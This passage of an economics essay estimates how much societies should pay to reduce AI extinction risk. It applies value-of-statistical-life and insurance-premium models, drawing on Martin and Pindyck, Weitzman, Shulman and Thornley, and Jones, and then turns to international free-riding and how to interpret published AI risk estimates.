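*Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. Participants considered preventing extinction a priority for society and thought it deserved far more resources than it gets. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely US voters, carried out on 10 and 11 June. Majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards for AI to deregulation, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

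These answers show broad support for doing something, but they do not measure willingness to pay. A person who agrees that AI risk should be a global priority might be willing to pay $20 a year or $2,000. The policy in the running example is worth up to $1,000 a year per person, or $4,000 for a family of four, and someone could strongly want an off switch and still refuse to pay that much.

People can strongly support protection against a catastrophe while their country spends little on it, as with asteroids. Chevalier cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 60% of US adults put asteroid defence at the top of NASA's priorities and 9% thought NASA should not do it. The US was spending less than $1 per person on it each year.

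Support for reducing AI risk may also be shallow. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, and warnings about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. But the test measured how well messages motivate people, and a person can be willing to pay for protection without wanting to campaign for it.

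A better survey would state a cost. It might ask respondents whether they would vote for a policy that lowered the risk of extinction over ten years from 1% to 0.9% but raised their taxes by a given amount. The researchers would vary the amount between respondents to find how large a tax increase people would accept. They would also need to vary the size of the risk reduction, because survey answers tend to change little with it, a problem known as scope insensitivity.

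If one group of respondents would pay an average of $200 to cut their risk of death by 0.01 percentage points, and another would pay $300 for a cut of 0.1 points, the implied VSL drops from $2 million to $300,000. The estimate then depends heavily on the size of the risk reduction that researchers choose to ask about. Respondents may be expressing general approval of safety, much as people give a customary amount to a charity without working out how much good it will do.

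Willingness to pay can reasonably rise less than in proportion to the benefit. A reader commenting on *Scope insensitivity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that someone who would spend $100 to save 10 swans need not be willing to spend $1,000 to save 100, because each dollar matters more as money runs out and because people think in terms of a fair share. Limited money does matter for large cuts in extinction risk. At $10 million a life, a one-percentage-point cut is worth $100,000 a person, which few households could pay. But limited money cannot explain why someone would pay $200 for a small cut and only $300 for one ten times as large, since neither sum is close to the limit of what most people can afford. Thinking in terms of a fair share could explain it, but then the answers measure what people think they owe rather than what the protection is worth to them.

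Chevalier asks how the public could judge whether spending is adequate when the probability of disaster is subjective and uncertain. This uncertainty also affects surveys, because a respondent who thinks the risk from AI is zero, or 20%, may answer with that figure in mind even if the question gives a different one. Researchers can ask respondents for their own estimates and adjust for them, but they cannot check those estimates against death statistics, which exist for dangerous jobs but not for extinction.

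## Large risks and the insurance calculation

Multiplying the VSL by the fall in risk works for small risks, but for large ones it gives sums that an average person could not pay. At $10 million a life, removing a 10% risk of death is worth $1 million a person, and removing a 50% risk is worth $5 million. An average American with 40 years left will consume only about $2.2 million in that time, so the calculated willingness to pay exceeds this total for any risk above about 22%.

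Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, make a similar comparison for the whole country. At the VSL they use, American lives are together worth about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of US GDP over the next 40 years. They conclude that adding up individual values overstates what a society would pay when many lives are at stake. But the sum goes wrong when each person's payment is large compared with what that person has, not simply when many lives are at stake. The running example also concerns the whole population, yet most people could pay its $10,000 over ten years.

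This happens because economists infer the VSL from small payments, and each dollar is harder to give up once people have to cut spending on housing and food. Martin and Pindyck cite a study by Hugonnier and two colleagues, who used the health spending of about 8,000 people to estimate both a VSL and the most that people would pay to escape certain death. The VSL was $8.4 million, but the payment to escape certain death was only $447,000.

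### The share of consumption people would give up

A better way to value a large risk is to ask what share of consumption, w, people would give up every year for the rest of their lives to remove it. This share is like an insurance premium and cannot exceed 100%.

No insurer could sell a policy against human extinction. Fire insurance works because few houses burn down in any one year, so everyone's premiums can cover the losses of a few owners. Extinction would kill everyone at once, leaving nobody to pay a claim or receive one. "Insurance" here therefore means spending on prevention, and the premium is worth paying only if it lowers the risk.

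Suppose everyone faces a single chance δ of dying now, and anyone who survives lives out a normal span and consumes the same amount, c, each year. Death scores zero, as in Jones's formula. People who run the risk have an expected utility of (1 − δ)u(c) for each year of that span, and people who pay to remove it have u((1 − w)c) for certain. WTP is the share that makes the two equal:

u((1 − w)c) = (1 − δ)u(c)

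Now set today's consumption to 1 and the value of a year of life to 6 times consumption, as Jones does in *The A.I. Dilemma*. If γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, and the equation becomes

7 − 1/(1 − w) = 6(1 − δ), which gives w = 6δ/(1 + 6δ).

If γ = 1, utility is 6 + log c, and the equation becomes

6 + log(1 − w) = 6(1 − δ), which gives w = 1 − exp(−6δ).

Plain multiplication gives w = 6δ in both cases.

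| Risk removed | Plain multiplication | WTP if γ = 1 | WTP if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 5.8% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 60% | 45% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 300% | 95% | 75% |

These percentages are new calculations using Jones's utility formula and his value of 6, not figures he published. With the running example's value of about 4.5, the figures in the last column fall to 4.3%, 31% and 69%.

For a risk of 1%, plain multiplication is only slightly too high, and for the policy in the running example the error is negligible. The $10,000 a person is equivalent to $250 a year for 40 years, and the exact calculation with γ = 2 gives $251 a year. The exact figure is slightly higher because people stop paying if they die, so a promise to pay every year for life costs them a little less than its face value.

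The same formulas cover a policy that lowers a risk without removing it. For a cut of Δ from a starting risk of δ, Δ/(1 − δ + Δ) replaces δ. Cutting a 10% risk to 5% is worth 24% of consumption when γ = 2, well over half of the 37.5% that removing the whole risk is worth. People give up their least valuable consumption first, so each dollar spent on the first half of the protection reduces their well-being by less than a dollar spent on the second half.

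A country would have to pay for AI safety before the danger arrives, rather than spreading a premium over a lifetime. Suppose people pay for ten years, any extinction happens at the end of them, and survivors have 30 years left. With γ = 2 and no discounting, WTP becomes 18δ/(1 + 18δ) of consumption in each of the ten years. Removing a 1% risk is then worth 15% of consumption, where plain multiplication gives 18%. For a 10% risk the figures are 64% and 180%. Paying over fewer years makes each payment larger, so plain multiplication becomes inaccurate at smaller risks than it does with a lifetime premium. A country could spread the burden over more years by borrowing from abroad, but the world as a whole could not.

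All of this assumes that consumption stays constant. Growiec and Prettner ask a similar question for an economy that AI also makes richer.

### What the formula implies about very large risks

The formula becomes less believable as the risk grows. With γ = 2, it implies that people would give up at most six-sevenths of their consumption to escape certain death. That would leave an average American with $8,000 a year, the level at which the formula makes life no better than death. Yet billions of people live on less and think their lives worth living. With γ = 3, this threshold rises to about $15,500, which is even harder to defend. With γ = 1, it falls to $139, which is too little to survive on.

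Martin and Pindyck have the same difficulty. They remark that for most people, living on a quarter of normal consumption is far better than dying. But in their main calibration, where γ is 3, their formula makes death only as bad as a fall to about 26% of normal consumption. The figures for a 50% risk are therefore rough at best, since they depend on how people would value a life much poorer than any in the VSL studies.

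People may also refuse to accept a risk that they would pay only a limited amount to remove. With γ = 2, removing a one-in-six risk of death is worth half of a person's consumption, but no amount of money would persuade them to take on that risk. This is because the utility of a year cannot rise above 7, and a five-in-six chance of 7 is worth only about 5.8, less than the 6 the person already has. With γ = 1, slightly more than tripling their consumption would persuade them. Posner's guess that most people would want billions of dollars to play Russian roulette is much closer to the result for γ = 2.

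### Willingness to pay to avoid Covid deaths

Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020) made a calculation of this kind early in the pandemic. In *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, they estimated that people would give up 41% of one year's consumption to avoid the deaths from Covid if the disease killed 0.81% of people, the rate in a study from Imperial College London, and 28% if it killed 0.44%.

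Plain multiplication gives a much larger figure. At the 180 years of consumption that Jones uses for the value of a life, removing a 0.44% risk of death is worth 79% of a year's consumption. Part of the gap comes from the curvature of the utility function. The higher death rate is 84% above the lower one but raises WTP by only 46%. The two answers that Hall and colleagues publish, 28% and 41%, both fit a utility function with γ = 2 if each life lost is worth about 87 years of consumption. At that value, plain multiplication would give 38% and 70%.

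The rest of the gap would then come from using 87 years instead of 180. That is plausible, because Covid mostly killed older people, who had fewer years left. The 28% is therefore not a direct guide to what people would pay to avoid an extinction risk of the same size.

The original result is 28% of consumption, though Jones later described it as 28% of GDP. At today's ratio of consumption to output, 28% of consumption is about 18% of GDP, which is between four and five times the output the United States actually lost. Treating the 28% as a share of GDP raises that multiple to seven.

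### Catastrophes that can happen repeatedly

Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, calculate a premium for catastrophes that can happen more than once. They measure this premium, the willingness to pay (WTP), as a share of consumption given up now and forever. In their model, consumption grows steadily, and catastrophes of a given type arrive at random with a fixed average frequency. Each one permanently destroys a random fraction of consumption.

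When there is only one type and γ = 2, their result reduces to

w = λD/(r + g)

where λ is the yearly frequency, r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate. D measures severity. If a catastrophe leaves a fraction z of consumption, D is the average of 1/z − 1, so a loss of half counts as 1 and a loss of 90% counts as 9. For a deadly virus, Martin and Pindyck assume a frequency of 2% a year and an average loss equivalent to about 17% of consumption, which makes D equal to 0.25. With r and g both at 2%, WTP is 12.5% of consumption.

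Adding six other threats (a climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes) raises that figure to 15.9%. These threats make people poorer on average in the future, and poorer people suffer more from losing a given share of what they have. Economists call this the effect of background risk, and in this model it raises WTP whenever γ is above 1.

### Why the values do not add up

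Background risk raises the value of stopping each catastrophe, but stopping all of them is worth less than the sum of the separate values. With γ = 2, the WTP figures for Martin and Pindyck's seven catastrophes add up to 46% of consumption, but people would pay only 34% to stop all seven. With γ = 4, the sum is 91% and people would pay 44%. Someone who has already given up a large share of consumption to stop one catastrophe values what is left more, so they will pay less to stop the next.

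Similarly, the values of removing separate extinction risks can't simply be added. Suppose a country faces two independent 10% risks of extinction, perhaps one from AI and one from an engineered virus. With γ = 2, removing either one alone is worth 37.5% of consumption, for a sum of 75%. But the chance of at least one disaster is 19% rather than 20%, because both could happen, and removing a 19% risk is worth 53%. After giving up 37.5% of consumption to remove one risk, people would give up only about 25% of what remains to remove the other.

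This can change which policies are worth adopting. If removing either risk costs 30% of consumption, each policy passes a cost-benefit test on its own. Doing nothing gives an expected utility of 4.86 for each year of a normal lifespan, removing one risk gives 5.01, and removing both gives 4.96. The country should therefore remove only one of the risks.

Background risk works differently for extinction than for lost consumption. The value of removing the first 10% risk stays at 37.5% when the second is added, because the second lowers people's chance of being alive to benefit and their chance of being alive to pay by the same proportion. If they have to pay before either disaster could happen, the second risk makes removing the first worth less. Jones notes that his model could include other extinction risks by discounting the future more heavily, and that small ones would hardly change his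 results.

Choosing among several policies takes more than ranking them by value or by cost. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three catastrophes and γ = 2. Stopping the largest is worth 50% of consumption and costs 33%, while stopping each of the two smaller ones is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. If a government could stop only one, it should stop the largest, but if it could stop any number, it should stop only the two smaller ones.

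Cheap policies can cause the same problem if there are enough of them. Suppose a society faces many small catastrophes, and stopping each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%. Martin and Pindyck find that it should stop 17 of them if γ = 2 and only six if γ = 4. The policy in the running example is worth about 1.2% of GDP a year for ten years, so on its own it would have little effect on the value of other programmes. But an analyst who values AI safety, pandemic defence and nuclear security separately and adds the results will overstate what the country would pay for all three.

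Using their own rough estimates of cost and frequency, Martin and Pindyck find that a society with γ = 2 should stop five of the seven catastrophes, but not the climate catastrophe or earthquakes. A society with γ = 4 should stop the climate catastrophe, but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. They call some of these estimates speculative, and the seven catastrophes do not include AI.

### Catastrophes that kill people

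The 2015 model measures every catastrophe as a loss of consumption. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2021), Martin and Pindyck add catastrophes that kill a random fraction of the population and leave the survivors' consumption unchanged. They use the VSL to convert each death into an equivalent loss of consumption.

They write that published estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) range from 3 to 10 times a person's lifetime consumption and average about 7. American consumption per person was $41,000 in 2017, or about $1.6 million over forty years, so a multiple of 7 gives a VSL of $11.2 million. The 7 corresponds to Jones's 6. If it is used in the insurance formula instead, with γ = 2, a catastrophe that kills 5% of people is as bad as a 26% fall in everyone's consumption.

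They then apply the model to pandemics. In their low-risk case, a pandemic occurs every 50 years on average and kills about 4% of the population, roughly the US death rate in the 1918 influenza. In their high-risk case, pandemics occur twice as often. They set γ at 3, the discount rate at 5% a year, consumption growth at 2% and population growth at 1%. The model also includes sharp economic contractions as a background risk.

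People would give up about 10% of consumption every year to end pandemics in the low-risk case, and 18% in the high-risk case. Background risk accounts for about 40% of the low-risk figure and 35% of the high-risk figure. Lowering the value of life from 7 to 3 times lifetime consumption cuts both figures roughly in half. The 5% discount rate also makes both figures lower than they would be at the rate of about 1% that Jones uses.

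Even with a value of 2 or 3, WTP for the United States would be $0.5 trillion to $1.3 trillion a year at 2018 consumption levels. The entire budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was then about $8 billion. Martin and Pindyck argue that the country should spend far more on pandemics, though they note that measures costing much less than WTP could greatly reduce the risk.

Their calibration does not apply directly to AI because it describes events that kill a few percent of people and can happen again, whereas extinction can happen only once. Their method of converting deaths into lost consumption still applies, because it depends on each person's chance of dying.

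### When willingness to pay has no limit

Martin and Pindyck have to assume that very severe losses of consumption are rare enough, because otherwise WTP in their 2015 model rises to 100% of consumption. The economist Martin Weitzman made this possibility famous. He argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that uncertainty about extreme outcomes can matter more than the choice of discount rate, which economists had been debating at the time. The paper's central result is known as the dismal theorem.

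Suppose a catastrophe leaves people with a fraction z of their consumption, and every value of z between 0 and 1 is equally likely. There is a 1% chance that they keep less than 1% of their consumption, and a 0.1% chance that they keep less than 0.1%. Each time z falls by a factor of ten, the probability also falls by a factor of ten, but when γ = 2, utility contains the term −1/c, so the loss becomes about ten times as bad. Each tenfold fall in z therefore adds the same amount to the expected loss. Since z can fall tenfold any number of times without reaching 0, the expected loss is infinite, and people would give up almost everything to remove even a tiny chance of such a catastrophe.

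A probability distribution has a fat tail if the probability of outcomes falls only slowly as they become more extreme. Weitzman argued that fat tails arise naturally when people have little data. With only a few observations, people cannot rule out that outcomes vary much more than the data suggest, and allowing for that possibility raises the probability they assign to extreme outcomes.

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist known for his models of climate policy, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions, in which the tail is fat enough and utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Taken literally, the theorem implies that society should spend nearly all its income to avoid any minute chance of ruin, whether from asteroids or climate change, and nobody behaves that way. He also argued that people can learn about a danger as it develops and act before the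 worst happens.

Weitzman responded in March 2009 with *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he cared far more about the basic ideas behind his approach than about their particular technical form.

Putting a finite value on life makes the expected loss finite. Jones's formula gives death a utility of zero, so a person can lose at most 6 units of utility for each year of life in a catastrophe. If we count people left with less than a seventh of today's consumption as no worse off than dead, the expected loss from the catastrophe described above falls from infinity to about 1.9 units a year. With γ = 2, removing a 1% chance of that catastrophe is then worth 1.9% of consumption, rather than nearly all of it.

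But the answer then depends heavily on how bad the worst outcome is. Weitzman's model has a parameter for this. BSI Economics' *Why should economists pay attention to extreme climate change scenarios?* compares it to a value of a statistical life for the end of civilisation or the natural world. Wage studies can't measure this parameter. The 6 in the insurance formula covers only what people lose by dying themselves. If people thought extinction was 100 times worse than that, perhaps because it would prevent all future lives, their WTP to remove a 1% risk would rise from 5.7% to 86% of consumption.

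## Whose lives count and which government pays

The running example counts only Americans alive today. On that basis, cutting extinction risk by 0.1 percentage point is worth $3.4 trillion. But extinction would also kill everyone in other countries and prevent all later generations from being born.

Counting everyone alive raises the value from $3.4 trillion for Americans alone to about $18 trillion. This estimate uses the OECD's averages for the value of a statistical life, which are about $7.8 million for each of roughly 1 billion people in other rich countries and $1 million for each of 6.9 billion people in poorer ones. Counting one future generation of Americans as well as the living would raise the American figure to $10.2 trillion, under assumptions Jones uses. If a government gives full weight to everyone who might ever live, the value has no clear upper limit.

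### A programme justified by living citizens alone

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future people don't matter. Both are sympathetic to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, but they think it is the wrong basis for a government's budget.

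They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For the risks over the next hundred years, they rely on the philosopher Toby Ord, who gives 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

or about 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people until 2035, so each person would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. That gives the average American a risk of about 1% over the decade, ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. Ord's 10% covers any AI disaster that destroys humanity's long-term potential, which could include a permanent loss of control that leaves most people alive, so the calculation may count too many deaths from AI.

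Shulman and Thornley then consider a ten-year programme costing $400 billion that would pay for vaccines and protective equipment, a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens, measures against nuclear war, and research on AI safety and governance. They assume it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage point. Each American's risk of death would fall by 5/9 of that, about 0.055 points, which would save 181,500 lives in a population of 330 million.

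They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the range that the Department of Transportation used in 2021, for a total of $1.27 trillion. They also assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later, and they discount that benefit at 7% a year, the highest rate in the federal guidance they cite:

181,500 × $7 million ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

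The programme therefore returns about $1.60 for each dollar spent. About 80% of the years of life it saves would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share is worth $517 billion, or $1.30 per dollar spent.

In the running example, a 0.1-point cut in risk is worth more than five times as much. Using $7 million rather than $10 million lowers the value of each life by 30%, allowing for survivors takes off another 44%, and discounting over ten years at 7% roughly halves what remains.

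### How narrowly the programme passes

To break even, a programme must reduce the risk by 0.062 percentage points if all Americans count, or by 0.077 points if only those now alive do. A programme that achieved only half the assumed reduction would not break even.

Shulman and Thornley defend the figure of 0.1 percentage points with a thought experiment. They imagine a huge number of worlds that match everything we know about ours and differ in what we don't know, and they think the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but it is a judgement, not a measurement. The baseline risk doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects how plausible the judgement is. If the risk over the decade is 1.85%, the programme breaks even by removing about 3% of that risk. If the true risk is a tenth as large, the programme has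 to remove about a third of it to break even.

The other inputs are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley consider a reduction of 0.5 points more realistic. With that reduction, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. The larger risk reduction, which is the input with the least evidence behind it, raises this ratio by a factor of five, and the other two changes together raise it by a factor of about 2.5. In another check, they value a year of healthy life at $100,000, a figure based on an old rule of thumb in American medicine. The benefit is then $412 billion, only 3% more than the cost.

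A programme can be worth more than it costs overall even if part of it is not. Suppose $100 billion of the $400 billion cuts the risk by 0.06 points and the other $300 billion cuts it by 0.04. The first cut is worth about $388 billion and the second only $258 billion, so the government should fund just the first $100 billion.

The measures on their list add up to about $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. Biodefence accounts for $176 billion, the wastewater network for $122 billion, and AI safety and governance for at most $10 billion. On the same cautious assumptions, that $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. The calculation therefore strongly supports an AI safety budget of $1 billion a year, but it is little help in deciding whether to spend hundreds of billions.

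The pandemic measures have a separate justification. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost. AI has not yet caused a disaster on that scale, so nobody can use past losses to make a similar calculation for AI safety.

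### Full weight for future people

The best-known argument for longtermism starts from the enormous number of people who might live in the future. If their lives would be good, and a future with more good lives is better, then extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. Shulman and Thornley object that many people reject this reasoning and that it would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk.

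If a government considered extinction 1,000 times worse than the loss to the people it would kill, then under the insurance formula with γ = 2, even the 0.1-point cut in the running example would be worth giving up 86% of everyone's consumption for life.

Shulman and Thornley write that such a government could pay researchers large salaries to stop working on technologies that carry even a very small risk, and build sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. It would pay for this by raising taxes and cutting Social Security, medical care and parks. They call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it in place.

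They also argue that it would achieve little more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The best ways to prevent extinction also save many living people at low cost, so a government using cost-benefit analysis would already fund them, and one measure often reduces the benefit of another. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak then becomes an existential catastrophe. Halving either chance cuts the combined risk of 1% by half a percentage point, but halving the other as well cuts it by only another quarter of a point.

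This argument works against giving future people full weight, but a government could give them some weight and still limit what it asks of the living. Most people think foreigners' lives matter without concluding that their government should spend nearly everything on foreign aid. Voters' views also change, and Shulman and Thornley themselves point out that environmentalism grew from a fringe movement into a major cause in about sixty years. A government that chooses partial weight still has to decide how much, and it can't work that out from the size of the future population.

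### What citizens would pay for the future

Shulman and Thornley would let citizens decide through their altruistic willingness to pay, which is what they would give up for their moral commitments, including concern for future generations. The law professors Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein argued in 2017 that cost-benefit analysis should include it. There is some precedent for this, since the US Justice Department has defended rules on wheelchair access partly on the basis of what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay for them.

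This money would go to things that help the future but do little for people alive today, such as refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Longtermists could try to persuade people to pay more, but they would commit to not pressing the government to spend more than citizens are willing to pay. Shulman and Thornley think this commitment would make other voters less afraid of working with them.

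EPA has warned that counting people's concern for others can overstate a policy's value, because someone who cares about other people also cares about the taxes those people pay. Shulman and Thornley reply that future generations won't pay for refuges built today. That is true if the government raises the money through taxes now, but less so if it borrows. Another objection is that charities could provide refuges instead. Shulman and Thornley answer that many people will contribute only if they know that others will too, and a tax can guarantee that.

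They are hopeful that people can be persuaded. In a survey they cite, 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone. That share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when respondents imagined a future much better than the present, though the survey didn't ask anyone to pay.

### One future generation in Jones's model

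Jones represents partial concern for the future with a single number, N_F, the effective number of future people for each person now alive. He values each future life at twice the average living one, because a newborn has about twice as many years ahead as a 40-year-old. The value of preventing extinction then rises by a factor of

1 + 2N_F

Jones's baseline sets N_F at 0. Raising it to 1 triples the value. An N_F of 1 could mean giving full weight to one future generation the size of the present one, or a tenth of full weight to ten such generations. Jones calls this modest altruism, and he considers the doubling conservative because future people may be richer and live longer.

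Optimal spending in Jones's model then rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP a year. Across his simulations, the average rises from 8.1% to 18.4%, and the share in which no spending is justified falls from 33% to 15%. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%, but spending almost twice as much lowers it only to 0.56%. This is consistent with Shulman and Thornley's claim about diminishing returns, but it isn't evidence for that claim, because Jones's formula assumes diminishing returns.

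The working paper's mismatched units affect both percentages. With consistent units and a value of $10 million a life, tripling that value raises the return on the first dollar spent on safety from about 40 cents to $1.20, and optimal spending from zero to roughly 2% to 3% of GDP a year. Tripling Jones's lower value of $6.8 million raises the return to only about 80 cents, so optimal spending stays at zero. A modest concern for the future can therefore determine whether any spending is worthwhile.

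In the running example, setting N_F at 1 raises willingness to pay (WTP) from $10,000 to $30,000 a person, or about 3.5% of GDP a year for ten years. Each American would pay the additional $20,000, or $2,000 a year, for the sake of people not yet born. Shulman and Thornley's $5 a year is only an illustration, and it is for refuges. But if Americans would also add only $5 a year for this policy, N_F would be 0.0025, and future people would hardly affect the result.

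### What a national calculation leaves out

About 4% of the people protected by a policy that prevents extinction live in the United States, but they account for nearly a fifth of the $18 trillion because richer people pay more for safety. A US government that counts only its own citizens therefore ignores most of the benefit. The Biden administration included harm to people abroad when it estimated the damage from carbon dioxide.

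The omission matters more for smaller countries. For a country with a fifth of America's population and half its VSL, Shulman and Thornley's programme would be worth about $65 billion, far less than its $400 billion cost. They also consider a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Its value to the United States is $646 billion, so it isn't worth buying for the United States alone, but it would be for a group of countries that shared the cost.

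Chevalier notes that Jones doesn't specify who would pay. His model has a single decision-maker who pays all the costs and receives all the benefits. She suggests the natural extension is for each government to pay in proportion to its GDP, but no institution exists to enforce this.

### Two countries and one shared risk

Suppose only two countries exist, A and B, each with 340 million people and a VSL of $10 million. Either can buy safety research in steps of $1 trillion, and the research protects both countries equally.

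| Spending on research | Further fall in extinction risk | Value to each country | Value to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $1 trillion | 0.08 points | $2.72 trillion | $5.44 trillion |
| Second $1 trillion | 0.04 points | $1.36 trillion | $2.72 trillion |
| Third $1 trillion | 0.02 points | $0.68 trillion | $1.36 trillion |
| Fourth $1 trillion | 0.01 points | $0.34 trillion | $0.68 trillion |

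Together, the countries should spend $3 trillion. A country acting alone would stop at $2 trillion, because a third trillion would cost it more than the added protection is worth to it. If A pays the $2 trillion, B has no reason to add anything. B gets $4.08 trillion of protection for free, while A gains $2.08 trillion after its costs. Each country would rather the other paid, so both may wait, and the research may never be done.

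*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same incentive in AI policy, where countries benefit when others restrict dangerous AI but want to keep their own advantages in developing it. Free-riding on research has a limit, since B's use of the results doesn't reduce A's $4.08 trillion of protection.

But other countries can undo one country's restraint. Chevalier warns that if the United States holds back its own AI, other countries may take more risk, particularly poorer ones, for which the immediate economic gains matter more.

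For example, suppose B is poorer and has a VSL of $2 million. A slows its AI industry at a cost of $1 trillion, which lowers the extinction risk by 0.08 percentage points. B can then earn $500 billion by selling less carefully tested AI to A's former customers, which raises the risk by 0.06 points. B values the 204,000 expected deaths among its own people at $408 billion, less than it would earn, so it goes ahead. The risk has now fallen by only 0.02 points, which is worth $680 billion to A, less than the $1 trillion A gave up.

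B's decision brings it a net gain of $92 billion but costs A just over $2 trillion. If A paid B $200 billion to show the same restraint, both would be better off. But A would need to check that B kept its promise, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that countries may sign agreements and carry on in secret, through classified programmes or private companies.

### When restraint is in a country's own interest

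Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) question the assumption that every country gains by racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, they model two states that each choose to race or pause. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that harms both. The result depends mainly on how bad each state thinks the catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely.

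If both states consider a catastrophe bad enough, both pause without an agreement. If they consider it less bad, each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same, or both may race, which is most likely when they are nearly level. In a fourth case, the leading state pauses because it fears a catastrophe, and the state behind races because the pause gives it a chance to overtake. This last case is close to Chevalier's worry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise notes that a country finds it harder to adopt safety measures that slow development when it believes others are not adopting comparable ones.

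A VSL calculation can suggest how bad the catastrophe should look to a government that cares only about its own citizens. Suppose the catastrophe is extinction and the rival has paused. Jones's formula implies that no amount of extra consumption could compensate for a 15% chance of death if γ = 2, whereas nearly tripling consumption would be enough if γ = 1. If the rival keeps racing, pausing removes only part of the danger, so the case for it is weaker.

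Some kinds of cooperation don't require much trust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by scientists from several countries, compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but share safety information. It suggests that rivals could cooperate on risk evaluations, risk-management standards and some methods of verification, because these give little competitive advantage. Better verification would also make it easier for one party to check that another was keeping an agreement.

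## Choosing the estimate of AI risk

The running example assumes a 1% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. Published estimates of the danger from AI vary far more than any other input. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates from computer scientists that range from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy). The estimates on the list differ partly because people disagree and partly because they were answering different questions.

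### What an estimate needs to state

Before using an estimate, an analyst needs to know which event it describes, which period it covers, whether it is conditional on advanced AI being developed, and how much safety work it assumes.

The event that a risk estimate covers matters because the VSL puts a price on deaths. Many estimates combine extinction with a permanent loss of human control, which could leave most people alive. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, but this is not an estimate of deaths. If a forecaster gives 10% for either outcome and thinks extinction makes up half of that probability, the number to use with a VSL is 5%. Losing control would also be a great loss, but we can't use wage studies to measure it.

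The period that a risk estimate covers is easy to misreport. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone "within the next decade" at more than 10%. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", which ends in 2030. Over that shorter period, the same 10% implies a yearly risk more than twice as high.

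Some estimates apply only if advanced AI arrives. Suppose a forecaster thinks superintelligence has an even chance of arriving within ten years and, if it arrives, a 20% chance of killing everyone. The extinction risk for those ten years is then half of 20%, or 10%.

Most people who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe have already allowed for the precautions they expect. An analyst who subtracts the effect of those precautions from such an estimate counts them twice.

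### Converting between periods

If the yearly risk is constant, the chance of surviving shrinks by the same proportion every year. A risk δ over T years then corresponds to a risk over t years of

1 − (1 − δ)^(t/T)

For a 10% risk over 75 years, the risk over ten years is 1 − 0.9^(10/75), or about 1.4%. Dividing by 7.5 gives 1.3%, which is close enough. For a 50% risk over 75 years, the formula gives 8.8%, but division gives only 6.7%.

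A constant rate fits AI poorly because the danger comes mainly from systems that don't exist yet, whereas an asteroid is about as likely to hit next year as in 2090. If those systems are 40 years away, nearly all of the 10% risk over 75 years falls after the next ten. If they arrive in five years, and people either lose control of them quickly or learn to manage them, nearly all of it falls within the next ten. The risk over the next ten years could therefore be anywhere from almost 0% to 10%.

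### Surveys of AI researchers

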